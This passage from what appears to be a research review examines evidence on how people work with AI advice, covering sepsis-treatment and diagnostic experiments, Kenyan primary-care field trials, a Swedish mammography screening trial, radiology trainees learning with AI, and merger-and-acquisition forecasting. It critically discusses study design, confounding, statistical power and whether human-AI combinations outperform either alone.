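Some experiments keep the order fixed and vary the form of the advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians how to use fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure to treat patients already diagnosed with sepsis. Each physician saw four to six written cases, all but one with AI advice in one of three formats. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

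| Advice | Optimal choices by physicians | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | |

The single recommendation produced significantly better decisions than the list of options to avoid. Some physicians found it confusing to see several conflicting options, and many who were told what to avoid said they would rather know what to do. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected these less directive formats to protect physicians from bad advice by making them think for themselves.

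Physicians who saw a single recommendation scored 9 points above those without advice and 25 points above the recommendation itself. The 9-point gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077), so the result does not establish synergy. The AI was also unusually weak on these cases. In records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations had looked better overall than the treatment the patients received, but the researchers chose complex cases because that advantage seemed to disappear in them.

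Treatments were arranged in a grid by amount of fluid and number of drugs. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians chose a square next to the recommended one 38.8% of the time, against 25.5% for physicians without advice. When it was good, they chose neighbouring squares less often than unaided physicians did. Sivaraman and colleagues call this pattern *advice adaptation*. Neighbouring treatments were also much more likely to be optimal than distant ones, although with six cases this may partly reflect where the best treatments lay on the grid.

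If the pattern holds, it contradicts the assumption in Sen and Jakkaraju's model that a person who inherits only failures from the AI can only continue them. Here the AI went first and its advice was often poor, but physicians seem to have used it as a starting point for something better. A study that records only whether people accepted or rejected the advice would miss this.

### Advice during the consultation

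In a real consultation, the physician also decides what to ask. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians each spoke with 20 simulated patients voiced by a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions during the conversation. This arrangement is closer to Raisch and Fomina's interactive search than to either fixed order.

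The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for physician and case, these included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the physician's first choice alone, the gain was 9.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Physicians could not consult references in either condition, so the gain over normal practice would probably be smaller. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

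The assistant also ran in the consultations without advice, but physicians couldn't see its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they couldn't. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8. Much of the apparent automation bias was therefore error that would have occurred without the advice, and the study was too small to show whether seeing the suggestion caused the rest.

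The hidden suggestions also provide an AI-alone score, but it depends partly on the physician, because the assistant had only the information that came up in the conversation. If a physician forgot to ask about chest pain, for example, the AI lacked that information too. Physicians using the assistant did about as well as the assistant alone, and the comparison was too imprecise to show whether there was synergy.

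Cusacovich and colleagues found that the assistant raised scores by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered them by 8 on the easiest. They rightly warn against relying on this result. They ranked difficulty by the unaided scores in the same experiment, which averaged three consultations per case. A case would count as hard if three physicians happened to do badly on it, and the next physicians would probably do better with or without AI.

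### Who answers for the decision

The instructions that accompany AI advice may matter too. In July 2026, Liu and Wu reported an experiment with 96 physicians in China (*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*). For each of ten written cases, physicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could change their answer if the two differed. The four arms varied only in what physicians read about responsibility for the result.

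| What physicians read | Final accuracy | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility (control) | 59.2% | |
| The physician bears full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% | −9.6 points |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | +12.5 points |

First diagnoses were about equally accurate in all four arms, so the differences arose after physicians saw the advice. The 12.5-point gain from the reminders was significant (p = 0.004), while the loss from shared responsibility was not (p = 0.07). Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility makes people less careful, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

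Physicians in the shared-responsibility and reminder arms agreed with the AI and changed their answers at similar rates, yet their final accuracy differed by 22 points. Either the reminders helped physicians tell good advice from bad, or the arms differed by chance. The paper doesn't report how many changes were right and how many were wrong, or how GPT-5.2 scored alone, both of which would help settle the question.

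Liu and Wu also report that physicians were much better calibrated with the reminders. They define the measure as the gap between a physician's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average gap in the reminder arm was 0.04. If the gap were measured case by case, physicians would have to be almost certain of every right answer and have almost no confidence in the wrong answers they submitted. The figures make more sense as average confidence minus average accuracy. On that reading, physicians in the reminder arm were slightly overconfident, and those who shared responsibility were overconfident by 38 percentage points.

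A smaller question is how the trial filled its four arms. Liu and Wu assigned 105 physicians by simple randomisation and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left exactly 24 in each arm. Chance would produce four equal groups about once in 900 attempts, so the platform probably filled a quota for each arm. A replication should publish how it fills its arms. Liu and Wu posted their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards.

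If a few sentences about responsibility can change accuracy by anything like 12 points, experiments on order need to keep every other part of the interface the same. The two arms in Everett and colleagues' experiment differed in more than order, because only the second-opinion physicians automatically saw the AI's comparison of the two analyses. Showing the comparison automatically in both arms, or in neither, would rule out this difference as an explanation for the 8.9-point gap.

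## Clinical diagnosis: field trials

Field trials can follow patients after the consultation to see whether they take their medicine and recover, which tests on written cases cannot do. In 2025, Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, hosted two studies of the same AI system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) measured the quality of clinicians' decisions as judged by other physicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) measured what happened to patients over the next two weeks.

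### A check that runs while the clinician writes

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. As an officer fills in the electronic record, AI Consult sends what has been entered so far to the language model GPT-4o and then shows a colour. Green means no concern, yellow means there is advice the officer can open or ignore, and red means a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing but doesn't have to follow. The order of work at each stage of the visit is human, AI, human.

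For the first study, Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers in each clinic. Some officers left before the start, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table covers visits after a month's induction. Its error rates are approximations calculated from the published reductions.

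| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. On treatment, their agreement was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. A bigger worry is that the raters saw only the record, which the AI also comments on. A fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better supported, and by the end of the study, officers with the AI wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the raters and employed several of the authors.

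At first, officers made little use of the warnings. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red flag unresolved. The AI also ran silently on visits by officers who didn't see its warnings, so Penda could count their red flags too. After managers coached the officers and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, the rate fell to 20% among officers who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among those who didn't.

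The reduction in diagnostic errors rose from 6% during the induction month to 16% afterwards, and the reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% to 13%. Korom and colleagues call the later effect significantly greater, but the published intervals imply p-values of about 0.18 and 0.07 for the two changes. Penda was also still improving the software during the first month, so the coaching may explain only part of the increase.

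The extra care lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without the AI to 16.4 minutes with it. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients never answered the calls.

### Better records, but no clear fall in treatment failure

The second study was designed to measure patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which arm it came from.

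The same panel reviewed 2,000 records. After adjustment, records from the AI arm had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the arm without AI (2.0%).

The estimate from the main analysis nevertheless favours the AI. It is an odds ratio, which divides failures per non-failure in the AI arm by the same figure in the other arm, so a value below 1 means the AI arm did better. The raw counts give (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560), or 1.08. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the ratio is 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

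The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two arms drew their patients from the clinics in different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI arm and 401 in the arm without AI, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. The table combines these real patient numbers with invented failure counts.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 16 of 401 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,088 (3.0%) |
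| Pipeline | 9 of 585 (1.5%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 986 (2.5%) | 34 of 1,178 (2.9%) |

In this example, the AI cuts failures by about a quarter at each clinic but looks harmful when the clinics are combined, because 92% of the patients with AI attended the clinic where failure is common, compared with 41% of the patients without it. Adjusting for clinic means comparing patients within the same clinic. The real analysis also allows each officer a separate failure rate, so one busy officer with many failures affects the result less than in the raw total.

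The adjusted figure is the better guide because it accounts for differences between the groups. It still doesn't show that the AI helped, since the interval runs from a 45% fall in the odds of failure to an 8% rise. The estimated odds of failure were lower with the AI in 14 of 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent results, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall one. Randomly splitting the officers within each clinic, as Penda did in the first study, would probably have avoided much of the imbalance.

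Carryover from the first study may also have affected the trial. The first study's rollout ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began enrolling patients on 22 April, in the same network and with about as many officers. Unless the new assignment matched the old one, some officers in the control arm had just spent weeks using AI Consult.

Officers who had the tool in the first study had probably learned from it. During that study, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool and stayed at 45–50% among the others. If former users kept their better habits, the trial understates the AI's effect on officers who have never had it. Researchers could also use the trial's records to estimate the skilling effect (the change in unaided work after a period with AI) by comparing control officers who had the tool in the first study with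 those who did not.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The physician panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them (92%), neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232 (23%). The panel considered 716 of the officers' responses (72%) unjustified.

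Refusals account for at most 232 of the 716 unjustified responses. In the other 484 or more, officers did at least part of what the AI recommended. At most 195 of these were cases of full compliance, so the panel must have faulted at least 289 partial responses. Those partial responses would count as successes in a log that records only whether an officer changed something after an alert.

Some officers may have had reasons the panel couldn't see. In the first study, officers complained that recommendations kept changing and that some drugs were not available locally. One kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Some officers also wrote up the visit after the patient had left for the pharmacy, when it was too late to change the prescription.

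The 92% figure covers only cases where the AI raised a serious concern, so it is not the AI's overall accuracy. The first study is more informative about the errors the AI missed. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the AI's last response on the diagnosis was red, and in 21% of visits where it was green. An officer who treats green as an all-clear would miss many errors.

Both Penda studies test augmentation, and the first supports it as far as the records can be trusted. Neither tests whether the officer or the AI should go first, because no group saw the AI's opinion before starting. They can't test synergy either, because the AI only commented on the officer's plan and never treated patients alone.

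### Why better decisions may not show up in patients

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that even much better reasoning may change outcomes very little, because much of primary care deals with illnesses that pass without treatment. A patient with a cold usually recovers with or without a needless antibiotic. An officer who overlooks high blood pressure will rarely see the harm within 14 days.

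Short-term outcomes can even make better care look worse. In the first study, patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if the raters thought they had received inappropriate medicines (7.9%, against 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones). Perhaps they were satisfied because they had been given something. If so, a tool that prevents needless prescriptions could lead more patients to visit another clinic, which would count as a failure in a study that measures such visits.

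The records may also have improved more than the care. The software let officers copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes, which could raise the panel's ratings without any change in treatment. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with fever with the AI and 79% without, and there was no clear difference in how often they started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. These groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, compared with 4 cents for running the model. This is one sign of a real change, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

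The trial was in any case too small to detect a modest benefit. Its planners hoped to halve treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Detecting the fall from 2.0% to 1.5% in the earlier example, which is close to the adjusted estimate, would take about 32,000 patients with the planners' allowance for clustering.

Even that may be optimistic. If every treatment failure results from a treatment error and the AI prevents 13% of those errors, as in the first study, failures fall from 2.00% to 1.74%, and a trial needs about 128,000 patients to detect the change. If only a quarter of failures result from such errors, it needs about 2.2 million. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations that estimate a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect an effect on hospital admissions and deaths, which affected 31 patients in their trial.

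Recruiting sicker patients would help more than recruiting more of the same kind. If 10% of patients would otherwise have a treatment failure, and every failure again results from an error, about 24,000 patients would be enough to detect the same 13% reduction. But the result would apply only to similarly sick patients.

### Letting the AI decide how many radiologists look

Breast cancer screening trials can measure *interval cancers*, an outcome that lies between the screening decision and the patient's eventual health. These are cancers that screening did not find and that come to light before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. A Swedish trial of 105,934 women used interval cancers to evaluate a division of work in which the AI went first.

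In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read every scan. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes an alternative in which an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In earlier research with the same AI, the top tenth contained 87–90% of the cancers found at screening.

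The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were to display only after reading the scan themselves. They were instructed to call back women in the top 1% of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The detection and workload figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the interval cancer figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Some counts are calculated from published rates and totals.

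| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The 44% cut in readings follows almost directly from the rule. Reading nine-tenths of scans once and one-tenth twice takes 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a saving of 45%. The trial had to show that fewer readings did not lead to more missed cancers. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI arrangement narrowly met this limit. The trial did not establish that the arrangement reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also allows for an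 increase.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was higher with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%). The AI arm had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had 65 more cancers in total, although the two arms should have had about the same number. Chance could account for some of the extra cancers. Others would have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused any trouble. All three effects raise sensitivity without preventing any interval cancers.

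The kinds of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and that the least aggressive grade of non-invasive cancer did not become more common. As in Kenya, it is easier to show that decisions improved than that patients became healthier, and the trial's results don't yet show whether fewer women will die.

The trial tested the sorting rule, the visible scores, the marks and the instruction about the top 1% together, so it can't show which part led to the extra cancers being found, or whether a low score made radiologists look less carefully. Showing the score for a random half of the scans and hiding it for the rest would test whether low scores have that effect. The trial also can't show whether AI should go before or after a person, because its comparison arm had no AI.

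It had no AI-alone baseline either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that did. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers (interval 0% to 9% more), and the AI alone found 2% fewer (interval 7% fewer to 4% more). This comes closer to testing Sen and Jakkaraju's abandoned claim that AI can often replace a person in parallel work, and in this trial it could, at least for finding cancers.

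### Learning to read scans with an AI

If AI takes over the second reading, new radiologists will get less practice at it. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how AI affects learning, with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital. The trainees, who were new to reading scans, judged 30 stored lung scans, so no patient's care depended on their answers. Half the scans showed cancers confirmed after surgery, and the other half showed growths that had stayed stable for three years.

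All the trainees heard a lecture and then attended a 25-minute video workshop on ten other cases. In the first experiment, which had 336 trainees, the researchers randomly varied whether the workshop included the AI's markings, measurements and cancer probabilities, and whether trainees could use the AI while judging the 30 scans. The table gives their accuracy.

| | No AI while judging | AI while judging |
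|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Training with the AI raised later unaided accuracy by 3.2 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 6.3). Access to the AI while making judgments raised accuracy by 7.7 points. No group achieved synergy, because none outperformed the AI alone, which scored 83.3%.

The AI seems to have helped trainees more if they had attended an AI workshop (by 10.3 points, against 7.7 for other trainees), but the 2.6-point difference has a standard error of 1.7. Trainees from that workshop rejected the AI's correct answers less often than the others did (16% against 23%), and rejected its five wrong answers about as often (66% against 67%).

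He and colleagues argue that the workshop also taught trainees when to overrule the AI. Their evidence is a second analysis in which the AI counts as diagnosing cancer only if its stated probability is at least 95%. Under that rule, a trainee who sees a probability of 80% and diagnoses cancer counts as overruling the AI, so the analysis is poor evidence of independent judgment.

Trainees who had the AI only while judging were more accurate overall than those who never had it, because they raised fewer false alarms, but they caught fewer of the cancers (71% compared with 79%). Trainees who had the AI in both phases caught 83%, which was not significantly different from the group that never had it.

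The researchers also simulated committees of three trainees from the same group, deciding by majority vote. Committees beat individuals by 2 to 3 points when the trainees judged without AI and by 7 to 8 points when they had it. Committees with AI in both phases reached 88.8%, higher than the AI alone. This fits Choudhary and colleagues' prediction that combining answers helps most when people make different errors. Although the trainees saw the same AI, they overruled most of its wrong answers, so they mostly did not share its errors. The AI gave only five wrong answers in this set, so other scans could easily give a different result.

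In the second experiment, three groups of 80 trainees judged scans 16 to 30 without AI. Those who had never had the AI scored 77.8% on these scans, and those who had used it on the first 15 scored 87.7%. The gain of 9.9 points (interval 6.0 to 13.8) is a positive skilling effect, though one might have feared that using the AI would weaken trainees' unaided performance.

The third group had seen only the AI's marking and probability for each workshop case, without the measurements, and scored 82.4%. He and colleagues describe this benefit as smaller than that of the fuller workshop in the first experiment, but it was larger, at 4.7 points compared with 3.2 for the fuller workshop. Since the two figures come from different sets of scans, they can't show whether the measurements matter.

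The experiments show that trainees can learn from an AI that gives them the answer, provided they still see the scan and have to commit to a diagnosis. These trainees also had a reason to try, because the top 3% won a cash prize. They were novices, who had little skill to lose, and the AI was removed after only 15 scans. The experiments don't show what happens to an experienced radiologist's skill after a year with the AI, or whether trainees would learn more by judging each scan before seeing the AI's answer.

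## Evaluating mergers and acquisitions

In He and colleagues' experiments, the trainees who learned from an AI were judging scans with confirmed answers, but a company that buys another has no comparable answer to check its judgment against.

### Who does what in a deal

An acquisition usually has four stages. The buyer screens possible targets, estimates what the promising ones are worth, inspects the chosen company's contracts and accounts (*due diligence*), and decides, normally at board level, whether to bid and how much. Screening suits an AI-first sequence, in which software ranks thousands of companies and people choose from the top of the list. But *Finding the Right Target in M&A*, a University of Gothenburg study, notes that researchers have paid little attention to how buyers use such tools. Valuation is parallel if an analyst and an AI each estimate a price and the firm averages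 the two, and sequenced if one starts from the other's spreadsheet. In due diligence, lawyers, accountants and tax advisers examine separate parts of the company in parallel, and each may work in sequence with an AI.

Whether the human or the AI goes first can differ between a whole deal and a stage within it. If an executive picks the target and an AI then drafts a valuation for an analyst to correct, the deal is human-first but the valuation is AI-first. A study of order therefore has to specify whether it classifies whole deals or individual stages.

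Legal due diligence shows how finely people can divide the work. Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Room to Report*, describe LEXI, a system that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS is developing with a law firm. It processes the data room, the online archive that a seller opens to bidders:

1. The AI labels each document as one or more of 72 types.
2. A lawyer accepts, edits or rejects the labels.
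3. The AI answers a set of questions for that type of document, such as which country's law governs a contract, and quotes the passages it used.
4. A lawyer checks the answers, adds recommendations and rates the risks.
5. The AI drafts a report from the checked answers, under instructions not to reassess the lawyer's ratings.
6. A lawyer revises the draft.

The work involves five handoffs, compared with one in Sen and Jakkaraju's model. The steps are also tightly coupled, because the AI's questions depend on the label. If a loan agreement is labelled a lease, the AI skips the questions about loans unless a lawyer corrects the label. Lawyers may not check it, since LEXI can apply a single clear label directly and leave them to concentrate on the uncertain ones.

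Hübers and colleagues tested the labels on two data rooms from real German deals, with 76 and 73 documents. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.4 put the correct label first for 98% of documents in one room and 95% in the other. For about three documents in the second room, the correct label was not among its first three suggestions, so a lawyer choosing from those could not have found it. An expert checked 41 extracted answers, and all matched the reference answers. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%, which matters because a single missed clause can change the price. Hübers and colleagues have not yet formally evaluated the reports or compared lawyers who use LEXI with lawyers who don't, so their results cover the AI's share of the work but not whether the collaboration helps.

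### Four imperfect yardsticks

Any such comparison needs a measure of success, which is hard to get for acquisitions. There are few deals, their outcomes take a long time to appear, and the outcomes of rejected deals are missing (selective labels). *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) points out that the outcome also depends partly on how well the buyer runs the combined company. A sound valuation can look wrong because managers handled the merger of two sales teams badly. Diagnosis mostly lacks this difficulty, since a doctor's treatment doesn't change which disease the patient had on arrival.

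| Yardstick | When it is available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative abnormal return | Within days | What investors don't yet know, including how well the buyer will run the company |
| Write-downs | Usually after years | Deals that went better than expected, and losses that managers have not yet admitted |
| Operating results | After several years | What the two companies would have earned apart |
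| Expert ratings | Within days, even for rejected deals | Whether the experts are right |

A write-down is an entry in the buyer's accounts recording that an acquired business is worth less than its previously stated value. It is good evidence that the deal was bad. The lack of a write-down is only weak evidence that a deal was good, because managers have some discretion over when to record one and a healthy business elsewhere in the group can hide the loss. Operating results, such as profit relative to assets, need to be compared with those of similar companies that did not merge, and a recession or a new competitor can outweigh the effect of the deal.

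Abnormal returns are the most common choice. Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026) give two reasons for using them in *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*. Share prices combine the judgments of many investors, some of whom know things that the managers don't, such as how competitors will respond. Investors may also be less prone to the overconfidence that leads managers to overpay, though Qu and colleagues grant that markets can be biased too.

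Suppose a buyer's shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market. The invented figures below cover the three days around its announcement.

| Day | Buyer's shares | Market | Predicted (1.2 × market) | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.5% | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.1% |
| Announcement | −4.0% | −0.5% | −0.6% | −3.4% |
| After | +1.0% | +1.0% | +1.2% | −0.2% |
| Sum | | | | −3.7% |

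If the buyer was worth $10 billion, its shareholders are $370 million worse off than the market's movement would predict. Perhaps investors think the buyer is overpaying by that much. But if the target's shareholders are receiving $500 million more than their shares were worth before, the two groups together gain $130 million, so the deal creates value even though the buyer is paying too much. The fall could also reflect something else investors learned that day, for example that the buyer's own growth must be slowing if it needs an acquisition.

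The 3.7% movement could also be noise. If the standard deviation of the shares' abnormal return is 1.5% over one day, it is about 2.6% over three days, and roughly one ordinary three-day period in six would show a movement of at least 3.7% in either direction. For a buyer worth $100 billion, an overpayment of $370 million would be 0.37% of its value and impossible to distinguish from noise.

Noise on this scale makes a trial on live deals very large. In Sen and Jakkaraju's data, forecasts of the return typically missed by about 7.6 percentage points. Suppose that working with an AI raised buyers' average return by a full point. With the usual 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial would need:

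deals per arm = 7.85 × 2 × 7.6² ÷ 1² ≈ 900

### Predicting returns under three arrangements

Sen and Jakkaraju avoided this problem by using past deals. They split their 33,860 acquisitions in half by date, fitted statistical models to the deals from 2008 to 2013, and used them to predict abnormal returns for the deals from 2014 to 2020. The machine in most of these models is LASSO, a regression method that penalises large coefficients and sets many coefficients to zero.

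In the expert-first arrangement, the expert contributes five deal characteristics chosen from research on acquisitions. Sen and Jakkaraju fitted one model for each of the ten ways to pick three of the five, using LASSO to select from the three variables and their pairwise products. In the machine-first arrangement, they used LASSO to select from all seven available variables and their 21 pairwise products. The third arrangement represents a novice with no judgment, so they kept every term, giving a model with 99 parameters. They then refitted the surviving terms in each arrangement by ordinary regression, with a separate average for each industry. The last column compares each model's typical error with that of a naive forecast, which predicts the earlier deals' average return for every later deal.

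| Arrangement | What stands in for the person | What the machine searches | Error relative to the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert first | A list of five variables from theory | 6 terms at a time | +0.17% (average of ten models) |
| Machine first | LASSO, as a proxy for managers who filter the machine's output | 28 terms | +0.19% |
| Novice | Nothing | No selection, 99 parameters | +0.28% |

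The three results came out in the order that Sen and Jakkaraju expected from their simulation. Nine of the ten expert-first models beat the machine-first model, three of them by a statistically significant margin, and all ten beat the novice model. However, as Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge, every model did worse than the naive forecast.

Its advantage is also very small. For a buyer worth $10 billion, a typical error of 7.6% is $760 million, while the average difference between expert-first and machine-first is about $150,000. The nine wins are not independent either, because the ten models share variables and predict the same deals.

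No experts or managers took part. LASSO represents the machine in the expert-first arrangement and the managers in the machine-first one, so the second arrangement could equally be described as a machine working alone. The choice of variables may also reflect hindsight. The researchers chose them after 2020, with help from the AI model Claude in running the study, and could have known which characteristics had mattered in the later deals.

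The results may depend less on who chose the variables than on how many there were. Each useless coefficient in a model fits some of the noise in the old deals and so makes predictions for new ones slightly worse. When none of the coefficients carries any information, a standard approximation gives:

rise in typical error ≈ coefficients ÷ (2 × deals) = 99 ÷ (2 × 16,930) ≈ 0.29%

This almost matches the novice model's 0.28%, so that model's result is about what one would expect if all 99 parameters were worthless. By the same rule, about seven useless coefficients would account for the gap of 0.02 points between machine-first and expert-first. A short list chosen at random might have done as well as the expert's.

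Sen and Jakkaraju could check this with their existing data. There are 35 ways to choose three variables from seven, and the expert's list allows ten of them. Running the same procedure on the other 25 would show whether the models the list allows predict better than the ones it excludes.

Even a clear win for the expert's list would provide little evidence about the simulation. Sen and Jakkaraju state that the experiment does not test the memory mechanisms, which are the different weights people and machines give to older results. They also acknowledge that their novice arrangement only loosely matches the simulation, where a weak person hands over to an AI that explores at random. The prediction that random exploration makes up for a weak start therefore remains untested. Because the models predict investors' reactions, a more accurate model would not necessarily pick better deals.

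Qu and colleagues used 286 variables instead of seven and found investors' reactions to acquisitions more predictable. They trained machine-learning models on 10,590 acquisitions by US public companies from 1976 to 2012 and tested them on 2,647 later ones. They conclude that buyers could have gained more by dropping the deals for which the models predicted a negative reaction. Because the gain is measured in abnormal returns, it shows that the models can predict investors' reactions, but not that the dropped deals would have failed. The study compares the models' predictions with managers' past choices, and no manager saw the predictions before deciding.

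### Experiments with investors and managers

Experiments on start-ups come closer to showing how people and AI systems judge a business. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) used ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European start-up programme, which had accepted five and rejected five. They gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. An AI also corrected the entrepreneurs' versions so that spelling mistakes would not affect the ratings. Then 250 people with investment experience rated the plans without knowing who had written them.

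The AI's versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average. The advantage was 0.29 for rejected applications and zero for accepted ones. Here a human wrote first and the AI took over a single section, and the AI helped after weak starts rather than strong ones. Sen and Jakkaraju's model implies the opposite for an AI that builds on what it receives. The evidence against the model is thin because there were only five accepted and five rejected plans, and investors' ratings may not predict which businesses succeed.

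The same paper shows how unreliable expert ratings can be. In a start-up competition, 137 judges rated 138 plans, with three to five judges for each. Agreement between individual judges was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect, while the AI's scores agreed with the judges' average at 0.51. It is tempting to conclude that the AI understood the plans better than the judges did, but averages are less noisy than individual scores. With four judges to a panel, two panels would agree at about:

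(4 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 0.57

So the AI agreed with the panel slightly less than a second panel of investors would have. Averaging also helps AI systems. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, had language models rank two sets of 60 business models. Individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble those of human experts.

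Agreement with experts doesn't show that a judgment is right, so Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) ran a forecasting tournament with real outcomes. The task was to rank 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Nineteen AI models and 346 managers compared the projects in pairs, while three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30. Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Forecasts were scored by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than chance.

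| Forecaster | Correlation with money raised | Share of the top five projects' money in the forecaster's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 85% |
| Best investor and best AI combined | 0.67 | not reported |

Combining the best investor's forecast with the best AI's gave a worse forecast than the AI alone, so parallel work produced no synergy here. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person who can overrule a much better forecaster adds mostly noise. The best AI's lead over the best investor is uncertain (p = 0.063), and picking the best of 19 models leaves more room for luck than picking the best of three investors. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was again among the strongest models in a second sample of 26 projects.

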